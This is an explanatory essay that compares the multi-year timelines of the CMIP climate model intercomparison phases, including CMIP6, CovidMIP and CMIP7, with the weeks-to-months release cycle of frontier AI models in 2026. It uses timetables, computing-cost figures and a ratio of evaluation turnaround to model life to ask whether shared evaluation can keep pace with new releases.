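# Multi-year climate model comparison and months-long AI release cycles: can shared evaluation keep pace?

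## What CMIP and frontier AI releases are, and how fast each moves

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international research programme in which climate modelling centres run the same simulations and publish the output, so that anyone can compare the models with each other and with the observed climate. It began in the mid-1990s and runs in numbered phases. The current phase, CMIP7, opened for data in June 2026. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer, typically a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, sells access to it and releases a successor within weeks or months. In both fields, new models arrive while people are still comparing the old ones. How serious this problem is depends on several speeds, which the usual contrast between "years" in climate science and "weeks" in AI does not distinguish.

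### Climate models, forcing data and the DECK

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the physics, chemistry and biology of the atmosphere, land and oceans. It divides the globe into cells and solves the governing equations for each cell, one time step after another. In a coupled model, the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice influence one another as the simulation runs. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute to CMIP7. Each centre builds its model differently and so gets slightly different results.

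Scientists can learn from those differences only if the centres use the same inputs. A simulation's external inputs, called forcings, include greenhouse gases, aerosols, changes in sunlight and volcanic eruptions. If two centres used different estimates of past eruptions, it would be hard to tell whether a gap between their simulated temperatures came from the models or the estimates. CMIP therefore recommends the same forcing data to every centre. The historical forcings run to 2014 for CMIP6 and to the end of 2021 for CMIP7.

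A phase is a round of CMIP with its own list of experiments, forcing data and output rules. Most of the experiments are optional, but centres must run the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, German for "climate"). In CMIP6, the DECK had four main experiments. The first runs the atmosphere alone over observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the second holds conditions at their pre-industrial state as a control, the third raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, and the fourth quadruples it all at once. Centres also had to simulate the period since 1850. According to Durack, Taylor and colleagues' history of the project, *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (2025), the organisers chose these experiments because centres typically run them anyway while developing a model. For the new phase, Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison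 Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, add the historical simulation to the DECK, along with runs in which the model calculates the carbon dioxide concentration from emissions.

### How long is a phase?

The common figure for a CMIP phase is six to seven years. Durack and colleagues give the years in which planning and operations began for each phase, so the figure can be tested against those dates.

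| Phase | Planning begins | Operations begin | Years between | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | 1 |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 1999 | 2 | 2 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 2004 | 1 | 12 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 2011 | 3 | 37 |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | 322 |

(There was no official CMIP4. The organisers skipped the number so that CMIP5 would match the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose reports draw on CMIP.)

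CMIP5 began operating seven years after CMIP3, and CMIP6 seven years after CMIP5. Counting CMIP6+, an extension of CMIP6 that began operating in 2024, adds a six-year gap. The common figure therefore holds for the phases since 2004 when measured between starts of operations. It does not hold for the early phases, which came three and then five years apart, or when measured between planning dates, which are five years apart for CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. It also looks a little short for CMIP7. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* records that, after target dates of 11 May and 1 June had slipped, the project's office told centres on 4 June 2026 that the archive could now accept CMIP7 data, about eight years after CMIP6 began operating.

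A scientist waiting for results might care more about the longer period from the first planning of a phase to the start of its successor's operations. That period was eight years for CMIP3, ten for CMIP5, and about thirteen for CMIP6, taking June 2026 as the end. The phases increasingly overlap because the lead time between planning and operations grew from one year for CMIP3 to three for CMIP5 and five for CMIP6, while the number of experiments grew from 12 to 322.

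The growth in lead time is less certain than the table suggests. Durack and colleagues also report that CMIP5 was formulated at a workshop in August 2006 and formally approved in 2008. Counted from the workshop, CMIP5 had a lead time of five years, the same as CMIP6. The planners of CMIP6 expected it to start in 2015, two years after planning began, but the table gives 2018. Whichever dates are used, CMIP3 went from planning to operation much faster than CMIP5 or CMIP6.

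### What a frontier AI release consists of

In AI, a release is a commercial product launch accompanied by documents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, describes a typical one. Subscribers can use the model in Anthropic's own apps. Programmers can send it requests from their own software through an interface called an API, at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $40 per million output tokens. Safeguards divert many requests about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. The launch includes a system card, which is the developer's report on its own safety tests, and a table of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

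That table is the closest thing in the release to an intercomparison, but it differs considerably from CMIP, where models receive the same forcings. It compares Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and two earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic chose the tests and ran the robotics one in-house. Some cells are empty, and on one cybersecurity test each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

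Even the date of a release can be ambiguous, because some users may get access before others. OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported general access on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in a security programme called Daybreak, on 3 September according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and ordinary subscribers were to get it later.

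### The pace of releases in 2026

The table below lists releases from three developers. The Anthropic entries cover its two upper lines, Opus and Fable, with dates from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The Google entries cover the Pro, Flash and Gemini 4 models. Their dates come from Google's Gemini API changelog and, for the November models, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which also date Fable 5.2. The OpenAI entries are the two flagship launches just described, GPT-5.6 at general access and Astra at first access.

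| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | Days since developer's previous entry | Days since previous entry of any developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | – | 14 |
| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 56 |
| 19 May | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89 | 33 |
| 28 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 9 |
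| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | – | 30 |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 12 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 3 |
| 13 August | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 | 20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 | 19 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 19 |
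| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 41 | 21 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 48 | 27 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | 1 |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 | 2 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic's releases came 40 days apart on average, and Google's 34. OpenAI has only one interval here, of 56 days. Across the three companies combined, the average interval was 16 days, and just under ten days from September on. The true intervals for OpenAI and for the field are shorter, because these figures leave out GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after Astra, as well as models from other companies that compete at this level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for example, overtook every Google model on one closely watched index in September.

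The interval between AI releases, like that between CMIP phases, depends on what one counts. Anthropic's interval falls to 25 days if its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models are included, and rises to about 76 if only the Fable line is counted. Google is the extreme case. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) notes that the promised flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, did not appear over the same summer. Google took 236 days to follow Gemini 3.1 Pro with another model above the Flash tier, Gemini 4 Argon.

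*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes Neon as the fourth model in seven weeks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (By the dates in the table, the four Gemini 4 models came out within 36 days, so the seven weeks presumably run from an earlier announcement.) At four releases every seven weeks, Google DeepMind would release about 209 models in the seven years between the starts of CMIP5 and CMIP6, or about 149 in the five years between their planning dates. That pace is unlikely to last for years, but slower rates would still produce many models between CMIP phases. One release every 16 days would give about 160 models in seven years, and the Fable line alone would give 33.

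### Model life, test life and turnaround time

The short interval between AI releases does not mean that a comparison of AI models has to be a hundred times faster than CMIP, because not every release makes the previous model irrelevant. Model life, the time a model stays in use, can differ greatly from the interval between releases.

Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 as its newest Opus after 70 days, but its withdrawal schedule, *Model deprecations*, lists Opus 4.6 as available until at least 5 February 2027, a year after launch. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, on 22 January 2027, after 424 days. Google moves faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash 56 days later, on 8 October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* gives 15 December as the date when Google will start sending Gemini 4 Argon's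 traffic to Carbon, nine weeks after Argon's release.

How long a model stays available also depends on the product. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot, its coding assistant, would drop Opus 4.6 on 1 September, 208 days after the model's release, when it would still have at least five months left on Anthropic's own platform. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still on Google Cloud's list of supported models in mid-November, weeks after Google had retired it elsewhere. Access can also be interrupted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so an evaluator who began on launch day had three days to work before losing access for nearly three weeks.

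Retiring a model limits evaluators more in AI than in climate science. CMIP centres publish their models' output, so researchers can keep analysing it after a centre moves to a newer model. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and the company lists the loss to comparative research among the downsides.

Tests also have a limited life. Test life is how long a test can distinguish the strongest models, and it ends in saturation, when they all score near the maximum. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, scored 64.9%. Another gain of that size would bring the score to the maximum. The DECK has no such ceiling because its experiments show how a climate model behaves rather than scoring it out of 100. Its atmosphere-only experiment descends from a 1989 project and is still in use.

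That leaves turnaround time, which runs from the moment an evaluator gets access to a model to the moment there is a result someone can use. On its own it cannot show whether a comparison is in time. What matters is its size relative to model life:

*ratio = turnaround time ÷ model life*

If the ratio is below 1, the result arrives while people still use the model, and they have the remaining share of the model's life to act on it. If the ratio is 1 or above, the model is already out of use when the result arrives.

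Suppose that a climate comparison takes three years to produce a usable result, and that centres keep the models in question for seven. The ratio is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, and users have four years in which the findings apply to current models. Now suppose that an AI evaluator needs 70 days, and that the model lasts 56, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did on Google's API. The ratio is 1.25. The AI evaluation was more than fifteen times as fast and came out two weeks late. Apply the same 70 days to Opus 4.5, with its 424, and the ratio drops to 0.17, better than the climate comparison. (The 70 days and the climate figures are invented; the lives of the two AI models are real.)

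If an evaluator gets access before launch, only the work done after launch should count against the model's life. With 30 days of early access, the late evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have come out on day 40 of 56. The definition of "life" also has to match how the result will be used. Someone choosing among the newest models needs an answer before the next release, which for Opus 4.6 meant within 70 days, while a company that has built a product on Opus 4.6 has at least a year.

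The release interval also affects workload. If each evaluation takes 70 days and a new model is released every 16 days, an evaluator covering every model must have four or five evaluations running at any time, however favourable the ratio is for each one.

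## CMIP6 and CovidMIP: where a climate comparison's time goes

In the example at the end of the last section, a climate comparison took three years to produce a usable result. That is about right for CMIP6, counting from when the models' output became available. The first data entered CMIP6's archive on 9 May 2018, and the IPCC published the report that relied on them in August 2021, 39 months later. But getting from the first planning workshop to the first data had already taken about five years.

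Seven years after that workshop, some of the same centres used CMIP6 models in a comparison called CovidMIP, which studied how the COVID-19 lockdowns affected the climate. They submitted their first results less than seven months after the first input data came out. CovidMIP therefore helps test explanations of why CMIP6 was slow.

### From a 2013 workshop to a 2021 report

Most of the dates below come from the history by Durack and colleagues.

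| Step | Date | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning workshop | 2013 | Interest from modelling centres in another phase |
| Call for experiment proposals | April 2014 | The workshop's outline |
| Review of proposals | Summer 2015 | Revised proposals and commitments from centres |
| Design paper | 26 May 2016 | The review |
| Forcing data and list of required output | Late | The agreed experiments |
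| First data in the archive | 9 May 2018 | Forcing data, a finished model, simulation, formatting |
| IPCC report | August 2021 | Published analyses of the output |

The workshop brought together climate scientists, researchers who build emission scenarios, and researchers who study the effects of climate change. They expected CMIP6 to run from 2015 to 2020. Nobody knew yet whether the IPCC would carry out a sixth assessment, but the planners wanted to be ready for one so that centres would not have to run many experiments at the last minute. The IPCC announced its schedule in 2016. CMIP6 opened about three years later than planned, so the centres presumably still had to rush some experiments.

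Agreeing on the CMIP6 experiments took roughly three years. In April 2014 the CMIP Panel, the committee that directs the project, invited researchers to propose model intercomparison projects (MIPs), each a set of experiments on a particular topic, such as clouds, ice sheets or volcanic eruptions. Some proposals overlapped, and all of them competed for the same centres' staff and computers. The panel would approve a MIP only if at least eight centres had committed to running its experiments. It reviewed the revised proposals more than a year after the call. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) then set out the agreed plan, with 21 MIPs.

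Another 713 days passed between the design paper and the first data. Centres spent some of that time waiting for inputs. Hewitt and Dunne (2024), writing on behalf of the panel in *Evolving The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) To Better Support The Climate*, mention delays to the forcing data and to the data request, the list of variables each simulation has to save. That list had grown from 986 variables in CMIP5 to 2,062. They do not say how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell how many of the 713 days the delays explain.

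Once the archive was open, simulation, publication and analysis overlapped, because centres could publish some runs while still working on others. Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024) collected performance figures from 14 institutions in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, and report that these institutions had finished all but some minor CMIP6 runs by the end of 2020. Researchers outside the modelling centres do most of the analysis, and the IPCC's authors assess the resulting papers.

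### Which steps have to wait for others?

Some of these delays are unavoidable, because one step needs the output of another. A centre has to finish its model before it starts the official runs. If it changed the code halfway through, it couldn't tell whether a difference between two runs came from the experiment or from the change. The finished model then has to settle, a stage modellers call spin-up. The deep ocean adjusts slowly, and until it does, the simulated climate drifts even if nothing is forcing it to change.

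The control run can begin only then, and most of the other core runs depend on it. The CMIP6 plan of ACME, a US modelling project since renamed E3SM, gives a typical order. The pre-industrial control run lasts at least 500 years. In one possible schedule, the historical run and the two carbon dioxide runs all start from the control run's state at year 101, so they have to wait for only its first 100 years.

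The historical run also needs the full record of forcings since 1850. The carbon dioxide runs don't need that record, so a centre can do them first if the historical data are late. Simulations of the future start where the historical run stops, so they can't begin until it finishes. The data request matters from the beginning because centres save only a fraction of what their models calculate. If a centre learns afterwards that it should have saved another variable, it may have to run the simulation again.

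The centre then formats the output. Each file has to contain one variable, with a standard name, standard units, and a description of the model and experiment that produced it. This is tedious for the centres, but it lets a researcher write one program that reads the output of every model. After a centre publishes its files, an analyst who wants to compare models has to wait until enough other centres have published the same experiment.

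The steps before simulation depend on each other less strictly. Centres can develop their models while the panel is still choosing experiments. They can also run the DECK before the optional experiments are final, if they have the forcing data and know which output to save. In principle, then, the three years of design can overlap with the work on the models.

### How much of the time is computing?

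Modellers measure speed in simulated years per day, which is the number of years of climate a model simulates in 24 hours. The next table shows the minimum lengths that Eyring and colleagues set for CMIP6's core runs, and how long each run would take at 10 simulated years per day.

| Run | Simulated years | Days at 10 years per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | 500 | 50 |
| Historical, 1850–2014 | 165 | 16.5 |
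| Carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | 150 | 15 |
| Carbon dioxide quadrupled at once | 150 | 15 |
| Atmosphere only, 1979–2014 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Total | 1,001 | 100 |

Now suppose that the model first needs 1,000 simulated years to settle, which adds 100 days. This figure is invented, and the real one varies a lot between models. Running everything in sequence would take about 200 days, but a centre with enough processors can finish in 150. After 100 days of settling and 10 days of the control run, it starts the historical and carbon dioxide runs alongside the control. They finish within another 17 days, when the control run still has more than three weeks to go, so the time needed after settling depends only on the length of the control run.

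Real speeds differ widely. Acosta and colleagues also report the "actual" speed, which accounts for delays such as waiting in the queue for a shared supercomputer. *The CPMIP Project* (Balaji, 2016) defines it by the time from typing "run" to archiving the last output file. The last two columns below use the actual speed.

| Model and where it ran | Simulated years per day | Actual simulated years per day | Days for 500-year control | Days with 1,000 years of settling first |
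|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM1-LR, Max Planck Institute | 55.6 | 22.7 | 22 | 66 |
| IPSL-CM6A, Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace | 12.0 | 11.5 | 43 | 130 |
| EC-Earth3, Barcelona | 15.2 | 9.87 | 51 | 152 |
| HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL, Met Office | 4.0 | 3.55 | 141 | 423 |
| NorESM2-LM, Norway | 13.84 | 3.03 | 165 | 495 |
| HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL, NERC (UK) | 4.25 | 1.06 | 472 | 1,415 |
| HadGEM3-GC3.1-HH, NERC (UK) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 1,471 | 4,412 |

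The two rows for HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL show how much the total time depends on the computing centre. The model ran slightly faster on NERC's machine than on the Met Office's, but including delays, the control run would take 472 days at NERC and 141 at the Met Office. Acosta and colleagues estimate that queues typically reduce a model's speed by about 10–20%, and that queues, interruptions and workflow problems together can increase the total time by 40–50%. Their figures are not fully comparable, because some centres counted only queue time and others counted all delays.

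The last row is an outlier. The HH version of the model has a very fine ocean grid, and nobody would choose it for a run of 500 years. It produced 65 useful years for CMIP6. Models like this may become more common, though. An article by CMIP (2026) puts a kilometre-scale model at around 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year, about twice the cost of HadGEM3-GC3.1-HH and more than 600 times that of IPSL-CM6A. (A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour.)

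On these figures, computing accounts for a small part of the roughly eight years between the CMIP6 workshop and the IPCC report. The 150 days of the worked example are 5% of that time, and the 495 days for NorESM2-LM are 17%. Computing could account for much more of the roughly two years between the design paper and the first data. Of that period, 150 days is 21% and 495 days is 69%, and a centre with a slow model or a busy machine could easily have needed most of it. But computing cannot explain the three years before the design paper, when the centres did not yet have a final list of experiments to run.

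This calculation leaves out the optional experiments, which used far more computer time than the DECK. Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris simulated 165,000 years for CMIP6. The core runs and the assumed settling come to about 2,000 years, or just over 1% of that. At the actual speed of IPSL-CM6A, one copy of the model would have needed 39 years to simulate all 165,000, so IPSL must have run many copies at once, about 13 on average if it spread the work over three years. Only 75,000 of the simulated years produced data of scientific value. The other 90,000 were used for settling, discarded runs and the like.

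So machine time probably did matter after 2018, when the centres were working through the long list of optional experiments. More computers would have shortened this stage, since most of the runs do not depend on one another, but staff would still have had to set up and watch the simulations. Four of the institutions in the survey reported spending between 115 and 450 person-months on running the simulations. The largest figure, from the French group CNRM-CERFACS, equals more than 37 years of work for one person.

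### CMIP6 was supposed to be continuous too

CMIP7's organisers describe it as a move from separate phases to a continuous programme. According to Durack and colleagues, modelling centres and other researchers had already wanted CMIP6 to be more continuous and more distributed than CMIP5, and the 2013 workshop produced a new structure with that aim.

CMIP6 had a small fixed core of experiments and a set of optional ones. A centre with a new model could run the DECK and compare the results with those from other models and from its own earlier versions. It could then run as many MIPs as it liked, or none. In CMIP5, centres had felt obliged to run everything.

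This worked in some ways, because a centre that missed the deadline for the IPCC report could still publish its data without waiting for CMIP7. Centres were still publishing CMIP6 data in December 2024, six and a half years after the first files. They added 3.3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in 2019, 3.1 in 2020, 1.8 in 2021 and 3.3 in 2022. More than 40% of the data arrived after 2021, too late for the IPCC report but still useful to other researchers.

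Researchers could also keep adding experiments to CMIP6 after its design was published. The design paper covered 190 experiments. By March 2020 the total was 322, including those from two MIPs added in 2018, one on removing carbon dioxide from the air and the other on why the poles warm faster than the rest of the planet. No centre had to run them all, but Hewitt and Dunne still list the number of requested experiments among the main burdens of CMIP6. Dunne and colleagues point out that the modelling centres do most of the work, while much of the credit goes to the people who publish analyses of the output. Someone who proposes an experiment therefore has a good reason to add it to the list, and does little of the work of running it.

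The inputs, however, were not updated continuously. CMIP6's historical forcings stopped at 2014, so a centre that finished a new model in 2021 would still have run its standard historical simulation only up to 2014. Continuous publication is of limited help if the experiment itself is going out of date. Updating the forcings is a large part of the change CMIP7 is trying to make.

### CovidMIP: first results in seven months

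In early 2020, governments restricted travel and business to slow the spread of COVID-19, and emissions fell. Simple climate models suggested that the effect on global temperature would be tiny. But such models cannot say much about individual regions, rainfall or the chemistry of the air, so a group of researchers organised a comparison of full Earth system models. Its dates look very different from those of CMIP6:

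| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First version of the input data | 14 May 2020 |
| Corrected version, after a major bug | 17 June 2020 |
| Version with better treatment of shipping | 14 July 2020 |
| Protocol paper submitted | 6 November 2020 |
| First results submitted | 8 December 2020 |
| First results accepted | 15 February 2021 |
| Protocol paper accepted | 19 May 2021 |

The first results came 208 days after the first input data, or 174 days after the first usable version. CMIP6's design paper came out almost two years before any data, whereas in CovidMIP one journal accepted the results three months before another accepted the description of the experiment.

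*Modifying emissions scenario projections to account for the effects of COVID-19* (Lamboll, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team prepared the inputs. Climate models need emissions data on a grid, which researchers usually produce several years after the event. The team could not wait, so it scaled down an existing scenario, SSP2-4.5, a middle-of-the-road projection of future emissions. It used phone mobility data, records of lockdown rules and flight counts to estimate roughly how far activity had fallen in each country and sector. It then had to guess how emissions would change. In the main version, emissions stay below the baseline until the end of 2021, at two-thirds of the most recently measured reduction, and return to normal during 2022.

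Each model started from its own SSP2-4.5 simulation on 1 January 2020 and ran for at least five years with the reduced emissions. The expected effect was small enough that random weather could hide it, so the organisers asked each group for at least 10 runs with slightly different starting conditions. Averaging the runs would cancel out some of the randomness. The organisers would have liked more runs, but a higher minimum might have discouraged groups from taking part.

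Twelve models produced over 300 simulations. *The Climate Response to Emissions Reductions Due to COVID-19* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) compared the average of each model's runs with that model's baseline. The clearest change was in aerosols, the small particles that block some sunlight. All 11 models with aerosol data showed less aerosol in 2020, with the largest reductions over southern and eastern Asia. Sunlight reaching the ground there rose by an average of 0.69 watts per square metre, compared with 0.21 globally. Most models also warmed there, but by less than 0.1°C, while runs of the same model typically differed by about 0.2°C. Jones and colleagues found no detectable effect on temperature or rainfall and concluded that the emissions cuts had been too small and too brief.

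This result was useful because it meant that the lockdowns did not make it necessary to replace existing projections. It was also preliminary, since Jones and colleagues left extreme weather, monsoons and air quality for later, and there could still be an effect too small to detect above the noise.

Working quickly reduced quality somewhat. Several models used ozone data with a small error, and their groups could not repeat the runs after the correction. Jones and colleagues estimate that the error changed the effect of ozone by less than 2%. The input data also kept improving. The fifth version of *Monthly aerosol emissions and GHG concentration projections from 2020-2025* (2021), the CovidMIP emissions dataset, came out on 17 January 2021, after the team had submitted its first results.

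### Does reuse explain the speed?

Jones and colleagues remark that designing and running a coordinated comparison often takes several years, whereas CovidMIP took months. The obvious explanation is that CovidMIP could reuse nearly everything from CMIP6. The models were ready, and every group in CMIP6's scenario project had already run SSP2-4.5, which gave them a starting point and a baseline. The input files used CMIP6's format, and groups saved the same variables as in their baseline runs. Output from eleven of the twelve models went into the CMIP6 archive. CMIP6's systems were too inflexible to register another MIP, so the organisers filed the experiments under an existing one.

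The computing part of this saving is an estimated 127 days, at 10 simulated years per day. To reach 1 January 2020 from scratch, a model would need to simulate 1,270 years: the assumed 1,000 years of settling, 100 years of control run, 165 years of history and five years of SSP2-4.5. At the same speed, a five-year CovidMIP run takes half a day. Ten take five days in sequence, but because they are independent, a centre can run them all at once.

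A saving of 127 days is substantial for a project that took 208, but it is far smaller than the difference between CovidMIP and CMIP6. CovidMIP must have saved most of its time on agreement and preparation, because nobody had to negotiate a new baseline scenario, output list or file format. The seven-month figure is therefore a little misleading, since CovidMIP relied on work that had started in 2013.

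By early 2007, centres had mostly finished the CMIP3 experiments, and several then quickly ran an extra set in which only one forcing, such as greenhouse gases or aerosols, changed at a time. Like CovidMIP later, these runs used finished models and an existing historical experiment. The CMIP Panel decided that so small a set did not justify a new phase, and the runs never entered a managed CMIP archive. The example supports the idea that a comparison can move fast when it makes a small change to existing work. It does not prove that reuse is enough, because researchers also wanted these results urgently, and centres in both cases may have put other work aside for that reason.

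CovidMIP's first results were also fast because they covered only a small part of the full protocol. The protocol has 15 experiments, including 31-year simulations of different economic recoveries and 52-year simulations that isolate the effects of particular pollutants. Running each experiment 10 times would take 4,870 simulated years per model, or 487 days if the runs were done one after another at 10 simulated years per day. The first paper used only the five-year experiment with the two-year cut in emissions. The recommended minimum for that experiment is 50 simulated years per model, about 1% of the total. The organisers reported these results without waiting for the longer experiments, which could use the same models, scenario, formats and archive.

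## CMIP7: fast-tracked experiments and plans for yearly updates

CovidMIP's organisers published the results of one small experiment before most of their protocol had been completed. CMIP7's organisers want to do something similar on a much larger scale. Dunne and colleagues write that centres in CMIP6 were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC report, so research that could have waited had the same deadline as the projections the report needed. CMIP7 sets a deadline for the urgent experiments and lets the rest run on their own schedules.

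### What "continuous" means in CMIP7

CMIP7's organisers call it continuous, but the word mostly refers to a set of separate schedules, and some of those are still only proposals.

| Activity | Schedule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DECK | Whenever a centre has a model ready | Running, mandatory for every model |
| Assessment Fast Track | In time for the next IPCC assessment | Running, optional |
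| Community MIPs | Each MIP sets its own | Running, optional |
| Extension of historical forcings from 2021 to 2025 | Some time during CMIP7 | Planned |
| New historical forcings and simulations | Every year | Proposed |
| New projections | Every five years | Proposed |

The DECK already worked this way in CMIP6. The new version needs 1,155 simulated years, about 15% more than CMIP6's core runs, based on the minimum lengths that CMIP IPO circulated in April 2025. Shortening the control run from 500 years to 400 roughly offsets the addition of three 30-year runs, which measure how strongly carbon dioxide and other human influences disturb the model's energy balance. Nearly all of the increase comes from the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide, which Dunne and colleagues recommend running for 300 years instead of 150 to better estimate how much the model would eventually warm.

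The Assessment Fast Track is new in CMIP7. In CMIP6, the CMIP Panel endorsed whole MIPs and then had to fit all their experiments and output lists onto one timetable. For the Fast Track, it picked individual experiments from the MIPs, including projections of the coming centuries, predictions for the next ten years, and runs that isolate the effect of a single cause. The intended users are the IPCC's authors and three groups that use CMIP output to produce more specific results: CORDEX (regional detail), ISIMIP (effects on things like crops and water), and ISMIP7 (ice sheets). These groups can't start until they have the climate data, and their own results also have to reach the IPCC.

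The Fast Track saves time by limiting the number of experiments. It does not speed up individual simulations, and it may not reduce the work of preparing output very much either. The CMIP7 data request had 1,991 variables in July 2025, compared with 2,062 in CMIP6, although the two lists may not count variables in the same way.

Everything else belongs to the community MIPs. Dingley and colleagues count 40 that are working with CMIP on their own timelines. In June 2026 CMIP IPO described how these MIPs will be able to request data after the first round of Fast Track production. Each MIP will choose variables from a central registry and send its request to the participating centres, without waiting for it to be merged with other MIPs' requests. This removes one cause of delay in CMIP6, but a centre that receives requests from 40 MIPs will still have to decline some of them.

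The design work also overlapped with later steps more than it did in CMIP6. For example, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the scenario framework, was published on 7 April 2026. By then, most of the input files for the first two scenarios were already available. The overlap had a small drawback, because the team renamed two scenarios and added a seventh in response to reviewers' comments while others were preparing the data.

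### Yearly history and five-yearly projections

Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025) set out the more ambitious plans in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*. They note that CMIP serves both researchers, who want freedom to try new experiments, and people who use the data for flood maps or company risk reports, who want the same product in the same format at predictable times. The second group mostly needs simulations of the recent past and projections of the future, which are by far the most downloaded data in CMIP.

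Hewitt and colleagues suggest that centres extend their historical simulations every year, because each year adds observations to compare them with. Centres would run new projections about every five years, because models and expected emissions change more slowly and the simulations are expensive. The global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of progress on climate change, also takes place every five years, so each set of projections could reflect recent changes in policy.

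Yearly updates would fill a gap. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update of the main climate statistics, appeared on 11 June 2026 and put human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C. CMIP7's archive had opened a week earlier for historical simulations that stop at the end of 2021. Anyone checking whether the new models reproduce 2022 to 2025 has to use a scenario for those years or wait for an update.

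Hewitt and colleagues would let a centre use the same model for two or more sets of projections, rather than require a new one in every cycle. This saves work. It also has a scientific advantage, because if the model stays the same, any change in the projections must come from the inputs.

Running simulations every year requires input data that is also updated every year. Vaishali Naik, who co-leads CMIP's forcings team, and colleagues argued for this in *Climate models need more frequent releases of input data* (2025). According to CMIP's summary, they want annual releases to replace an update cycle of five to seven years.

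How much would this help? Suppose that the inputs are already *L* years out of date when they come out, and that the next release follows *T* years later. A centre that starts at a random time then uses inputs that are, on average, this far behind:

*average age = L + T ÷ 2*

CMIP7's historical inputs end in December 2021, and CMIP IPO announced the complete set on 29 October 2025, so *L* was about 3.8 years. With a seven-year cycle, the average age is 7.3 years and the maximum is 10.8. Yearly releases reduce the average to 4.3 and the maximum to 4.8. Nearly all of the remaining delay is *L*, which more frequent releases do not reduce. To shorten it, the data providers would have to prepare each release faster.

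Dunne and colleagues ended the historical simulations in 2021 because estimates of more recent emissions of aerosols and other short-lived pollutants are less certain. A yearly service would have to include these less certain years and correct them later. If a new release only adds a year, a centre can continue each run from where it stopped, which takes less than two and a half hours at 10 simulated years per day. If the release also changes the data back to 1850, the centre has to repeat the entire historical run, which takes more than 17 days. Yearly updates therefore take little computing time only if the data for earlier years stay unchanged, even when better estimates exist.

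### Should climate modelling become an operational service?

An operational service delivers the same product on a fixed timetable, with its own staff and budget, as weather services do with forecasts. Several climate scientists want a similar service for climate projections. Dunne and colleagues cite Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman's *The need to operationalize climate modelling* (2023) and Stevens's *A perspective on the future of CMIP* (2024), among others, for the view that more sustained use of climate models might serve assessments and climate services better than CMIP does.

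Governments, universities and companies increasingly depend on CMIP data, but CMIP is a research project that relies partly on in-kind contributions from modelling centres. Repeating last year's historical run with one more year of data is useful to a city planner but does very little for a researcher's career. As long as the work depends on researchers' interest, it will tend to happen when there is something new to publish.

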